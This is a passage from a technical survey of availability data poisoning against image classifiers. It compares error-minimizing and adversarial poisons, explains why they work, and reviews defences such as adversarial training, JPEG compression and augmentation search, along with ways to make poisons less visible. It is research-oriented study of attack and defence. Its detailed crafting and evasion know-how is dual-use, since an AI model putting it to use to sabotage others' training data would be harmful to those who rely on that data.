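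The linear classifier that Yu and colleagues fitted to the perturbations alone supports this. It predicted labels perfectly from error-minimizing noise, DeepConfuse's noise and class-targeted perturbations, and with 91.5% accuracy from untargeted ones. The standard activation function makes the crafting models piecewise linear, but the results hardly changed when they replaced it with a smooth one, so the linear separability doesn't seem to be a by-product of that function.

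To test whether separable noise is enough to ruin training, Yu and colleagues made their artificial block patterns without using any pictures or any crafting model:

1. Give each class a different corner of a high-dimensional cube.
2. For each image, draw a random point near its class's corner.
3. Turn each coordinate of the point into a block of uniform colour, 8 by 8 pixels, and fit the blocks together into an image.
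4. Scale the result down to a root-mean-square change of 6/255 and add it to the picture.

Generating the patterns for all of CIFAR-10 took under three seconds on a processor. They cut a ResNet-18's clean accuracy to 13.5% on CIFAR-10, 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and 11.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. VGG-11's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed higher, at 28.3%. The patterns contain no features of any class, so a poison can evidently work without such features.

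Liu and colleagues report that deep networks trained on several existing poisons behave more like linear models, and suggest that this keeps the networks from learning complex features. Their attack uses a linear classifier to make noise that encodes the label while making the image less informative to that classifier.

One objection to separability as a complete explanation is that some strong poisons lack it. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that autoregressive noise, in which each value follows from its neighbours by a fixed rule, is even less separable than clean CIFAR-10 images. In their own tests, it still left a ResNet-18 with only 17.41% accuracy. They also put adversarial poisons among the less separable kinds, which conflicts with Yu and colleagues' figures of 91.5% and 100%. The two groups may not have measured the same thing, because Zhu and colleagues examined perturbed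 images as well as the perturbations alone, and the images could hide a pattern that is obvious without them.

The other objection is that separability doesn't predict how much harm a poison does. Untargeted perturbations were the least separable of the five kinds Yu and colleagues measured, yet networks trained on them had the lowest clean accuracy in the comparison. Networks trained on error-minimizing noise, which was perfectly separable, had about three times that accuracy. Among poisons that a network can learn easily, something other than separability must determine which do more harm.

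### An easy shortcut or real features under the wrong label

Adversarial poisons probably do more than provide a plain shortcut, because their perturbations contain real features of a wrong class. The difference appears when the victim model classifies a clean image.

The table gives the scores for a clean picture of a cat. As in the earlier example of dogs and cats, $v$ stands for the visible content and $n$ for the perturbation. Here the class-targeted poison pushes airplanes toward "cat".

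| Training data | Score for "cat" | Score for "airplane" | Score for "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shortcut | $v$ | 0 | 0 |
| Class-targeted poison | $v$ | $n$ | 0 |

A plain shortcut is missing from the clean image, so it adds nothing to any class's score. The victim still classifies a cat correctly if it learned even a little about what cats look like. To do serious harm, the shortcut has to stop the victim from learning the visible content. Then $v$ is close to zero, and the prediction depends on chance or some general preference for one class. Accuracy should fall toward 10% on CIFAR-10 but not much below it, and there is no reason for the victim to label cats as airplanes in particular.

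The class-targeted poison only needs $n$ to be larger than $v$, so $v$ doesn't have to stay near zero. Accuracy can then fall well below chance. This is the only account in which clean test images contain the pattern the victim learned to use, so only it predicts systematic class swaps.

The scores fit this distinction fairly well. In the four comparisons above, victims trained on error-minimizing noise scored between 19.85% and 24.82%. Guessing would score about 10% on the 10,000 test images, so these victims had learned something about the visible content. Adversarial poisons took accuracy below chance in two of the four comparisons. Fowl and colleagues also found the predicted swaps in their class-targeted victims.

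Low accuracy alone can be misleading when some classes are clean. After Yu and colleagues added error-minimizing noise to a single CIFAR-10 class, the victim correctly classified only 2.4% of clean images from that class, compared with 94.6% from the other nine. The victim may have learned a shortcut, for example predicting "bird" only when the noise was present and assigning birds without noise to one of the clean classes. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they perturbed only the birds. The victim assigned birds to other classes but didn't assign other images to "bird". When the poisoner perturbs every class, there is no clean class to which the victim can assign unperturbed images, so it isn't obvious how a shortcut could push accuracy far below 10%.

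Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that victim networks respond differently to the two kinds of noise. They used one noise pattern per class, added it to training images from that class, and trained a network on the result. They then added one class's pattern to test images from other classes. With error-maximizing patterns on 20% of the training images, the network assigned more than 75% of these test images to the pattern's class. Random and error-minimizing patterns had to be on at least 80% of the training images to have a similar effect.

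Huang and colleagues suggest that images with error-maximizing noise are hard examples, which force the network to focus on them. The wrong-label account is more specific. When most of the data is clean, the network learns what cats look like, including their non-robust features. An airplane that carries cat features but has the label "airplane" then produces a large error, and learning the perturbation is one way to remove that error. An airplane with error-minimizing noise is already easy to classify from the picture, so the network has less need to learn the noise.

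The two accounts are compatible. Class-targeted perturbations predict the label perfectly and are easy to read, so they make good shortcuts, which helps explain why the victim model relies on them. They also carry features that appear on clean images of another class, which explains the particular mistakes the model later makes on clean images. Error-minimizing noise seems to act mainly as a shortcut. The two kinds of noise also differ in frequency content, so image compression affects them differently.

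### How quickly the victim learns the poison

If a shortcut works by keeping the victim model from learning the image content, then how early in training the model learns the shortcut matters. To measure this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2022) recorded the first epoch when the training loss fell below 0.5. They compared it with the victim's peak accuracy, which is its highest clean accuracy at any point in training. Most other papers report only the final accuracy.

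Test accuracy peaked lower for poisons that the victim learned sooner. Comparing only final accuracy can miss a large difference. One error-maximizing poison was seven times less effective against a victim who stopped training after the eighth pass. To exploit this, a victim needs some clean test images to determine when to stop, because accuracy on the poisoned data keeps rising.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also made synthetic poisons meant to be quick to learn. Some divided the image into regions. Patterns with more regions were generally learned faster, but the lowest peaks came from patterns with 4 and 16 regions, so speed wasn't the only factor. Smooth, low-frequency patterns did worse overall, and the variants that took longest to learn also had the higher peaks. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 was arbitrary, and a correlation across different poisons can't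 show that speed itself causes the harm.

Huang and colleagues found that a victim could escape class-wise random noise by stopping training after about 15 passes through the data, but error-minimizing noise stayed effective throughout training. Error-minimizing noise may therefore be the safer choice for a data owner when the victim stops training early.

Learning speed fits the shortcut account more naturally than the wrong-label account. Once a network has fitted the training set using a shortcut, learning about the cats visible in the images can reduce its loss by almost nothing. With an adversarial poison, the network can keep learning real features of cats because these still help it fit the training labels, even though they lead to the wrong answer on clean images.

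*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, a later paper by Sandoval-Segura's group, found that the class-targeted victim's internal features became more useful as training continued, while those of networks trained on one random pattern per class were useful only early on. Even a plain shortcut therefore doesn't stop a victim from learning usable features at the start, though the shortcut may later displace them.

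### Less information shared with clean images

Zhu and colleagues look for an explanation that covers every kind of poison, including those that aren't linearly separable. They measure the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and its features for the poisoned versions, which is how much can be inferred about one set of features from the other. If it is low, how the network represents a poisoned cat is little help in predicting how it represents a clean one, and what the network learned from poisoned cats is unlikely to carry over to clean ones.

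Mutual information is hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions, so Zhu and colleagues project the features onto single dimensions and measure it on those projections. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Estimated mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 0.712 |
| Random noise | 94.11% | 0.675 |
| Error-minimizing | 24.17% | 0.640 |
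| Adversarial | 11.21% | 0.587 |
| Autoregressive | 17.41% | 0.562 |
| Their own method | 9.95% | 0.497 |

Every effective poison had lower mutual information than random noise. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends. Across the ten perturbations tested, the rank correlation between the loss of accuracy and the loss of mutual information was 0.78, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

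The correlation depends a good deal on the two extremes: random noise, which did almost no harm, and the researchers' own method, which they designed to lower mutual information. Without these two, the correlation among the other eight poisons falls to 0.57, too weak for eight points to rule out chance. The measure separates working poisons from ineffective noise, but it is a poor guide to which of two working poisons is stronger.

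Zhu and colleagues also found that shallow networks lost less accuracy and less mutual information than deep ones. A linear classifier trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images still got more than 30% of clean test images right. They consider this a problem for the shortcut account, since a linear shortcut should mislead a linear classifier most of all. The objection has some force, but a linear classifier has much less accuracy to lose. The one Yu and colleagues trained fitted less than half of the clean training images. A change of 8/255 can also shift a linear classifier's scores by only a limited amount, whereas the layers of a deep network can amplify it.

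Mutual information can't account for class swaps, because it ignores which label goes with which feature. In a simplified example, the victim's predicted classes replace its features. The victim is assumed to classify every poisoned image correctly, and those predictions are compared with its predictions for the clean originals.

| Victim's behaviour on clean images | Clean accuracy | Mutual information |
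|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 3.32 bits |
| Always makes the same swap for each class | 0% | 3.32 bits |
| Guesses at random | 10% | 0 bits |

A victim model that labels every cat an airplane keeps all the information about the class, so it has the same mutual information as a perfect classifier, even though this is the best result an adversarial poisoner could hope for. An adversarial poison should therefore have higher mutual information than a plain shortcut that does equal damage. The comparison with autoregressive noise supports this, since the adversarial poison had higher mutual information and lower accuracy. The comparison with error-minimizing noise is inconclusive because that noise did much less damage.

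The method Zhu and colleagues derive from their account also looks like a way to make better shortcuts. They prove, under assumptions about the feature distribution, that an upper bound on mutual information falls as the poisoned features within a class become more alike. They then craft noise that pulls the features of each class together and pushes those of different classes apart. This would also make the noise predict the label more consistently, so the method's success is evidence for either explanation.

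### Victims who use contrastive learning

The two kinds of poison differ more under contrastive learning because the victim trains most of the network without labels. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested both kinds on CIFAR-10, against ordinary training and SimCLR.

| Training data | Ordinary training | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 18.47% | 89.31% |
| Adversarial | 6.94% | 76.66% |

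SimCLR reached 91.18% accuracy on clean data. Error-minimizing noise lowered that by less than two points, while the adversarial poison lowered it by more than 14. Both accounts help explain the difference. A shortcut helps a network predict labels, but SimCLR learns to match two altered copies of the same picture, and knowing the class helps little with that. The colour changes used to make those copies may also destroy simple patterns. Adversarial perturbations alter features that a network uses to recognize objects, so they can interfere with training even when it doesn't use labels.

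The size of the damage is less certain. Wang and colleagues measured 48.4% for an ordinary class-targeted poison against SimCLR, well below 76.66%. The gap may arise because a victim can fit the final classifier to either clean or poisoned images, so two laboratories that choose differently could report quite different scores for the same network. Wang and colleagues compare the two options.

Error-minimizing noise can be made stronger against contrastive learning. Wang and colleagues added SimCLR's strong augmentation when crafting both kinds of poison, then mixed in some clean images. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

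| Share poisoned | Victim's training | Untargeted | Class-targeted | Error-minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Ordinary | 84.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |
| 95% | SimCLR | 74.2 | 76.8 | 69.7 |
| 90% | Ordinary | 89.2 | 86.6 | 82.2 |
| 90% | SimCLR | 79.9 | 82.1 | 74.5 |
| 80% | Ordinary | 91.2 | 89.8 | 87.6 |
| 80% | SimCLR | 83.9 | 85.5 | 79.7 |

The augmented error-minimizing noise did the most damage in all six rows, beating the better of the two adversarial poisons by between two and seven points. Its advantage was larger against SimCLR than against ordinary training when 80% or 90% of the images were poisoned, but smaller at 95%, where it was 4.5 points against SimCLR and 6.5 against ordinary training.

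Clean images weakened all three poisons. With every image poisoned, the augmented class-targeted poison left an ordinary victim with 9.2% accuracy and a SimCLR victim with 39.1%. Leaving one image in twenty clean raised these figures to 82.1% and 76.8%. So a company that receives new photos every day would have to perturb them before anyone could scrape them, which favours methods fast enough to keep up with the uploads.

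## Defences that undo adversarial poisons

A victim who has no clean images can still recover most of the accuracy lost to an adversarial poison. Adversarial training works because the perturbations are small, and JPEG compression works because they are finely textured. On CIFAR-10, either defence raises clean accuracy from below 10% to about 83%. Many other common ways of altering training images recover almost no accuracy.

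### The guarantee behind adversarial training

An adversarially trained network learns to correctly classify every image within the defence budget of each training image. If a training image is poisoned, its clean original is one of those nearby images. Tao and colleagues turned this observation into a proof in 2021. Let $\hat{x}_i = x_i+\delta_i$ be the poisoned version of image $x_i$, and suppose the victim's defence budget equals the poisoner's budget, $\epsilon$.

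1. The poisoner moves no colour value by more than $\epsilon$, so $\hat{x}_i$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x_i$.
2. Distance is the same in both directions, so $x_i$ also lies within $\epsilon$ of $\hat{x}_i$.
3. Adversarial training uses the largest loss found anywhere within $\epsilon$ of $\hat{x}_i$. That maximum is at least as large as the loss at any single point in the region, including $x_i$:

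$$L(F(x_i;\theta),\,y_i)\;\le\;\max_{\|x'-\hat{x}_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(F(x';\theta),\,y_i).$$

4. Averaging both sides over all the images shows that the ordinary loss on the clean data is never larger than the adversarial loss on the poisoned data.

The victim can try to lower the right-hand side without seeing any clean images, and the left-hand side can't exceed it. The argument holds for any network and any method of computing the perturbations. Tao and colleagues state it for whole distributions of data, but the reasoning is the same.

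The bound also applies when the network misclassifies some images. If a network correctly classifies everything within $\epsilon$ of 60% of the poisoned training images, it must correctly classify at least 60% of the clean originals. It therefore cannot show the gap seen with ordinary training, where Fowl and colleagues' victim network correctly classified 99.99% of the poisoned images but only 6.16% of their originals.

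The bound does not guarantee that the adversarial loss will become small. PGD also does not always find the largest loss near each image, so the victim is minimizing an estimate that may be too low. The proof covers only the unpoisoned originals of the training images, so accuracy on new images depends on how well the network generalizes, which Tao and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Results and the choice of budget

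In Fowl and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on their class-targeted poison from 7.25% to 83.01%. With Tao and colleagues' own class-targeted poison, accuracy rose similarly, from 15.70% to 84.18%. The same network scored 85.18% after adversarial training on clean data, so the poison lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. In the group's 2022 experiments, which used Fowl and colleagues' method, the drop was larger, at about five points.

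Among variants of adversarial training, FAT, which introduces harder perturbations gradually, scored 86.05% on Tao and colleagues' poison, and GAIRAT, which gives some images more weight than others, scored 79.61%. Adversarial training also helped networks that learn without class labels by predicting how far a picture has been rotated.

Random noise is no substitute for adversarial perturbations of the same size in training. It left Tao and colleagues' victim at 17.32% accuracy and Fowl and colleagues' at 6.55%. As a rough calculation, suppose that a poison perturbation moves all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8, some up and some down, and the victim adds random noise between −8 and 8 to each value. The noise opposes the perturbation at about as many values as it reinforces it, so it typically strengthens or weakens the overall pattern by only about 1%. PGD can find the direction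 that cancels the pattern completely. In the Gaussian model with 30,000 weak features, this raises the victim's clean accuracy from 16% to 84%.

The victim doesn't need to know the poisoner's budget exactly. Tao and colleagues varied the defence budget on CIFAR-10 against poisons with a total length of up to 0.5. Against adversarial and hypocritical perturbations computed separately for each image, the best defence budget was about 0.25, half of what the proof requires. Against patterns shared by a whole class, it was about 0.4 for those from a crafting model and 0.1 for random ones. Larger budgets slightly lowered accuracy. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) also report in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* that adversarial training weakens poisons even when its budget is smaller than theirs. Protecting robustness as well as clean accuracy is harder and can require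 a budget larger than the poisoner's, as it did against the hypocritical poisons.

The kind of change that adversarial training allows matters more than its exact size. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset in which every picture has a handwritten digit stacked above a CIFAR-10 photo. The digit is so easy to read that networks ignore the photo. When the digits were replaced with random ones, an ordinarily trained VGG-16 scored 49.1%, about the same as guessing. Adversarial training that allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave 51.6%. When it allowed any change to the digit and none to the photo, accuracy rose to 91.2%. However, this required knowing which half of the picture held the shortcut, and a victim usually wouldn't know that about an unfamiliar poison.

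### What adversarial training costs

Tao and colleagues used seven PGD steps for each training step, which makes training roughly eight times as expensive.

A more serious problem is that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.62% to 85.18% even without a poison. On ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 trained on clean data, and they expect a poison to make it worse. They therefore describe adversarial training as a poor solution for the victim, although they list its success among the main limitations of their attack.

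The poison still makes the images less useful to a scraper, but it does not meet a data owner's goal of making them worthless. Fowl and colleagues' victim model scored 82.30% after ordinary training on 5,000 clean images, so a scraper who trains adversarially on 50,000 poisoned images gets little more from them than from a tenth as many clean ones.

### A poison that adversarial training does not remove

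A poison can substantially harm an adversarially trained network even when the defence budget is at least as large as the poison's, which researchers had come to doubt. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) set both budgets to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and their poison lowered the network's clean accuracy by 13.31 points. They report that this is seven times the effect of earlier attacks and equivalent to throwing away 83% of the training data.

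An adversarially trained victim model largely no longer relies on non-robust features, so the poisoner has to damage the features that remain. One method does this by making the features of different classes overlap, called entangling. The poisoner uses a crafting model that has had some adversarial training, so it relies on features that small changes can't easily reverse. The poisoner computes the average features of each class, then alters every image to push its features away from its own class's average or pull them toward another's.

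This does not contradict Tao and colleagues' proof. The loss on clean images is still no larger than the adversarial loss on the poisoned ones, but the poison keeps the adversarial loss high. In a simplified example, two pictures from different classes have colour values that all differ by 30. A network can correctly classify everything within 8 of each picture, because the two regions are 14 apart. If the poisoner moves each picture 8 toward the other, the pictures differ by only 14, the regions overlap, and no network can correctly classify everything in both. Real photographs usually differ by far more than this, so the overlap that matters is in the features a network can learn, not in the colour values.

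Wen and colleagues found that the attack also works with larger defence budgets, on unfamiliar architectures and when the poisoner controls only part of the data. They also showed that a hybrid poison could harm ordinary and adversarially trained victims at once. Still, a loss of 13 points is much smaller than the loss of more than 80 points that Fowl and colleagues' poison causes in an ordinary victim. A network that would have scored 85% after adversarial training would still score about 72%, which is enough for some uses.

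### Augmentation and noisy gradients

Some defences need less computation because they alter the training images without searching for the worst change. Fowl and colleagues tested several that the poisoner had not prepared for. The table gives the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 victims trained on the class-targeted poison, averaged over five runs.

| Defence | What it does | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
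| None | | 7.25% |
| Random noise | Adds noise of up to 8/255 | 6.55% |
| Cutout | Blanks out part of each picture | 8.11% |
| CutMix | Pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes the labels | 10.09% |
| Gaussian smoothing | Blurs each picture | 11.94% |
| Mixup | Blends two pictures and their labels | 15.86% |
| DPSGD | Limits each image's effect on training and adds noise | 24.61% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on the worst nearby images | 83.01% |

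Most of these defences leave the link between the perturbation and the label intact. If Mixup blends a poisoned dog image and a poisoned truck image in equal parts, the result contains both perturbations at half strength and is labelled half "dog" and half "truck". When CutMix pastes a patch from one image into another, it copies the patch's perturbation too and changes the label to match. Cutout removes only part of the perturbation, which covers the whole image.

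Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DPSGD), a training method from privacy research, caps the size of each image's gradient and adds noise so that no single image can influence the network much. This can help against an attack that relies on a few unusual images. In a fully poisoned set, however, thousands of images push the network toward the same false association, and capping each image's gradient does not remove their shared effect. DPSGD also often lowers accuracy considerably, even on clean data.

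### JPEG, greyscale and the texture of the noise

Compression works much better. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023), the victim compresses the training images with simple, standard methods and then trains a network as usual. The researchers tested this on 12 poisons and report these clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 for one of them, Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison:

| Defence against the class-targeted poison | Clean accuracy |
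|---|---|
| None | 8.17% |
| Greyscale | 9.11% |
| JPEG | 83.87% |
| Greyscale and JPEG together | 81.94% |
| Adversarial training | 83.31% |

Against adversarial poisons, JPEG compression works as well as adversarial training and takes about a seventh of the time, while greyscale alone barely helps. Greyscale works better than JPEG against error-minimizing noise. Liu, Zhao and Larson attribute the difference to the frequency of the perturbations. A low-frequency pattern changes gradually across the picture, like a faint tint, while a high-frequency pattern changes from one pixel to the next, like grain.

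They found that the frequency depends on how thoroughly the poisoner has trained the crafting model. Adversarial and hypocritical perturbations come from a fully trained network and are mostly high-frequency. Error-minimizing noise comes from a network trained only briefly, alongside the noise, and is mostly low-frequency. A likely reason is that networks tend to learn broad, smooth patterns early in training and fine detail later, so a poisoner who attacks a barely trained network can exploit mainly smooth patterns.

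JPEG compression removes fine detail. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns, because people hardly notice small errors in them. Suppose a fine pattern has a strength of 3 in the clean picture, the poison raises it to 15, and the step is 40. Both values round to 0, so compression removes the poison's change to that pattern. Rounding can occasionally enlarge a change, for example when the poison raises a strength from 18 to 30 and JPEG rounds this up to 40. Such errors depend on the picture as well as the poison, so they should predict the label less consistently.

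Greyscale removes colour instead. A standard formula for the grey value is

$$0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B.$$

If a poison raises red by 8 and lowers green by 4, the grey value rises by only 0.04 and the pattern nearly disappears, but if it raises all three colour channels by 8, the grey value rises by 8 and the pattern survives. Greyscale therefore works against poisons that rely on smooth differences in colour, but it leaves fine changes in brightness, which are apparently enough for the class-targeted poison to work.

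JPEG works and Gaussian smoothing doesn't, although blurring also reduces high frequencies. This may be because a blur weakens a fine pattern by the same proportion in every image without deleting it, so the pattern still predicts the label and a network can learn to amplify it. JPEG's rounding can delete a weak pattern completely while keeping a strong one. The strength of the blur and the compression would also matter, and the two results come from different laboratories.

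Compression also destroys some of the picture. Li and colleagues measured this with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. With clean training images, accuracy fell from 84.10% without compression to 82.64% at JPEG quality 90 and 73.95% at quality 10, where the damage is visible. With training images that contained error-minimizing noise, accuracy rose from 61.82% to 68.22% and 74.46% at the same settings. At quality 10, the poisoned images were therefore as useful for training as the clean ones, and the remaining loss came from the compression. Data owners have since designed poisons to survive compression.

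### Choosing augmentations that raise the loss

Augmentation can work if the victim picks the transformations that raise the loss most. UEraser, a 2023 defence, uses three kinds of transformation: one distorts the picture with irregular, cloud-like patterns, one swaps the colour channels, and one draws a random operation from a standard list. For each training image, the victim tries several random combinations and trains on the one with the highest loss. This resembles adversarial training, but the changes can be much larger than 8/255 and don't have to follow the gradient.

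Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, searched a larger set of up to 18 transformations, including rotation, colour changes and blur. Their method, GAA, has three stages:

1. Train a network on the poisoned images until it relies on the poison.
2. Freeze this network and use gradients to find combinations of transformations that raise its loss, with a penalty for changing the picture too much.
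3. Train a new network on transformed images. For the first 50 of 200 epochs, use the hardest of several transformed copies of each image, and after that use a single random copy.

The search should favour transformations that break the poison's pattern, because those that leave it intact won't raise the frozen network's loss much. To run the search, the victim needs only the poisoned images, not clean data or knowledge of how the poisoner made the perturbations.

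The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for victims trained on Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison. "Random choice" means drawing combinations at random from the same set of transformations as GAA.

| Victim | GAA | Random choice | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.0% | 77.29% | 88.39% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.17% | 83.54% | 89.10% |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.99% | 76.78% | 87.5% |

The older method does best on two of the three networks and is within half a point of the best on the other. The ResNet-18 figures for GAA and random choice, and the MobileNetV2 figure for random choice, are identical to those that Dang and colleagues report for error-minimizing noise. This may be a copying error, so these figures need some caution. The ResNet-50 figures differ between the two poisons and show no advantage for the gradient search.

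GAA was also at a disadvantage in this test, because Dang and colleagues had searched for its transformations on error-minimizing noise and reused them for the adversarial poison. With the same transformations, a ResNet-18 reached only 22.10% accuracy against autoregressive noise, compared with 89.36% for UEraser. For another poison, a new search on data containing that poison raised accuracy from 54.95% to 85.88%. A search on the adversarial poison might improve the 80.0% too, but Dang and colleagues leave that to future work.

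UEraser's small set of transformations doesn't guarantee a good defence either, since its accuracy on error-minimizing noise ranged from 69.24% to 83.88% depending on their order. Dang and colleagues note that it also takes longer than ordinary training, needing 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 instead of 30.

### Purification with generative models

A victim can try to restore the clean images instead of training a network to tolerate the poison. One way is to use a diffusion model, which learns to generate realistic images by removing noise a little at a time. The victim adds enough noise to a poisoned image to drown out the perturbation, then has the model remove the noise. The model fills in the lost detail with detail typical of natural images, which is unlikely to include the poisoner's pattern.

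In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, adding only noise, of up to 8/255, did not help the victim. Stronger noise would hide more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, so the victim needs a model to rebuild the picture.

*BridgePure* (2024) deals with a victim who has a small leak of information about the protection. Suppose a company offers a tool that adds protective perturbations to any photo a user uploads. Without knowing how the tool works, the victim can upload some clean photos, collect the protected copies and train a generative model to turn each copy back into its original. The model can then clean protected photos whose originals the victim has never seen.

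Keeping the perturbation method secret does not protect a data owner if the tool is open to the public, because anyone can use it to make pairs of clean and perturbed images. An owner who perturbs a dataset once and releases only the result gives away no such pairs. General-purpose purification instead needs a diffusion model trained on clean images that resemble the poisoned ones. A victim with a private collection of such images could train a classifier on them directly, so purification is most useful when a suitable model is already public.

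### Starting from pretrained weights

Some poisons are much less effective against pretrained networks. To check that the pretrained features were responsible, Li and colleagues replaced the layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network, one group at a time, with randomly initialized ones. The more layers they replaced, the worse the network did on poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

The pretraining data also has to be relevant. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on images with error-minimizing noise.

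| Pretraining data | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 16.42% |
| SVHN house numbers | 28.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.58% |
| ImageNet | 61.82% |

A network that already recognizes animals and vehicles appears to resist the poisons better than one trained only on digits. More recent architectures did better still. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, kept more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against one of the poisons.

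These results may not hold for adversarial poisons, which use features that a pretrained network may already have learned. Repeating Li and colleagues' experiment with a class-targeted poison would settle this and require no new method.

### Choosing a defence without knowing the poison

A victim who can tell that the poison is adversarial would choose JPEG compression and avoid greyscale conversion. A victim who can't tell would struggle to choose, because any held-out images are poisoned too, and comparing defences on them would tend to favour using no defence.

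A small set of clean, labelled photographs solves most of this problem. With 100 of them, a victim could measure an accuracy of 84% to within about four points, which is easily enough to tell whether JPEG compression or greyscale conversion works better against the class-targeted poison. The victim could take or label that many in an afternoon, though 100 images would be far too few to train on.

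A victim with no clean images can combine greyscale and JPEG. The combination scores only two points lower than JPEG alone on the class-targeted poison, and it also works against the low-frequency poisons that greyscale removes. UEraser needs no information about the poison either, and it scored between 83.88% and 90.21% for a ResNet-18 on all six poisons in Dang and colleagues' tests. Adversarial training requires a rough idea of the perturbation's size and type, but 8/255 is a common enough budget to be a reasonable guess. It is the only one of these defences with a proof, although Wen and colleagues' attack shows how much accuracy a victim can lose while the proof still holds.

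## Making adversarial poisons less visible and harder to filter

A smaller perturbation is harder to see but usually makes a weaker poison. But size is only a rough guide to visibility, and the patterns people are least likely to notice are often the easiest to remove by compression.

### What a limit on each colour value misses

The usual budget limits the largest change to any colour value, regardless of the change's location or pattern, so it doesn't reliably control visibility. *Active Image Indexing* (2022), a paper on altering images so that search systems can recognize copies, reports that a change of at most 4/255, half the usual poisoning budget, was visible in flat areas such as sea and sky. A change of up to 23/255 was much less visible because the researchers used a model of human vision to shape it.

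A perturbation's visibility also depends on its pattern. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that people can see smooth perturbations of 16/255 in large photographs, but describe ordinary adversarial perturbations as imperceptible at the same budget and even at 32/255.

Researchers use several other measures. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the average squared change and is higher for smaller changes. Like the budget, it does not depend on the pattern of the changes. If every colour value changes by 8, the PSNR is 30.1 decibels (dB), and if every value changes by 2, it is 42.1 dB.

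The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images. Suppose that a patch has mean brightness $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ before the change, and $\mu'$ and $\sigma'^2$ after it, and that $c$ is the covariance between the two versions. Then

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu\mu'+k_1)(2c+k_2)}{(\mu^2+\mu'^2+k_1)(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+k_2)}.$$

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are usually about 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. Identical patches score 1. The table applies the formula to invented patches with an average brightness of 150. "Fine noise" moves each value up or down by 8 at random.

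| Patch | Change | Largest change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth sky | Fine noise | 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.51 |
| Coarse grass | Fine noise | 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.97 |
| Smooth sky | 8 added everywhere | 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.999 |

SSIM correctly penalizes noise more in the sky than in the grass, because it is more visible there. But a uniform color shift barely changes the score, so SSIM is a poor check on tints.

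LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, measures distance in a neural network's feature space. Both images pass through a trained network, and the score adds up the differences between their features at several layers:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\phi^l_{hw}(x)-\phi^l_{hw}(x')\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi^l_{hw}$ is the normalized list of features at position $(h,w)$ in layer $l$, which has $H_l\times W_l$ positions, and the weights $w_l$ come from fitting the score to human judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS matched human annotators' answers better than the perturbation's total length did, even when the network had not been trained.

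LPIPS relies on a network, so adversarial perturbations can distort its score. *R-LPIPS* (2023) raised the score above 0.5 for nearly every image in a set of ImageNet photographs, using changes of at most 0.05 per value (about 13/255) that the paper calls nearly imperceptible. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) also attacked LPIPS with PGD and shows an example with no visible changes. A poisoner who uses PGD also changes a network's features, so LPIPS may overstate how visible an adversarial poison is.

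*RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. It does not call even the 8/255 images imperceptible, because a low LPIPS shows only that the measured distortion is small, and finding out whether people notice the change requires asking them.

A poisoner can add any of these measures to the objective as a penalty. Fowl and colleagues tried this with their gradient-alignment attack at 8/255. The victim reached 44.82% accuracy without a penalty, 51.09% with an SSIM penalty, 53.39% with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, and 69.8% with one on total length. The team judged the gain in appearance from example images and reported a single result for each penalty, so we can't tell from these figures which penalty gives the best trade-off. An adversarial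 poison might also respond differently to these penalties.

### Limiting a perturbation to low frequencies

Another option is to restrict which patterns the perturbation may contain. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites each colour channel as a sum of waves. Each wave has a coefficient that gives its strength. For a channel $X$ of $d \times d$ pixels, the coefficients are

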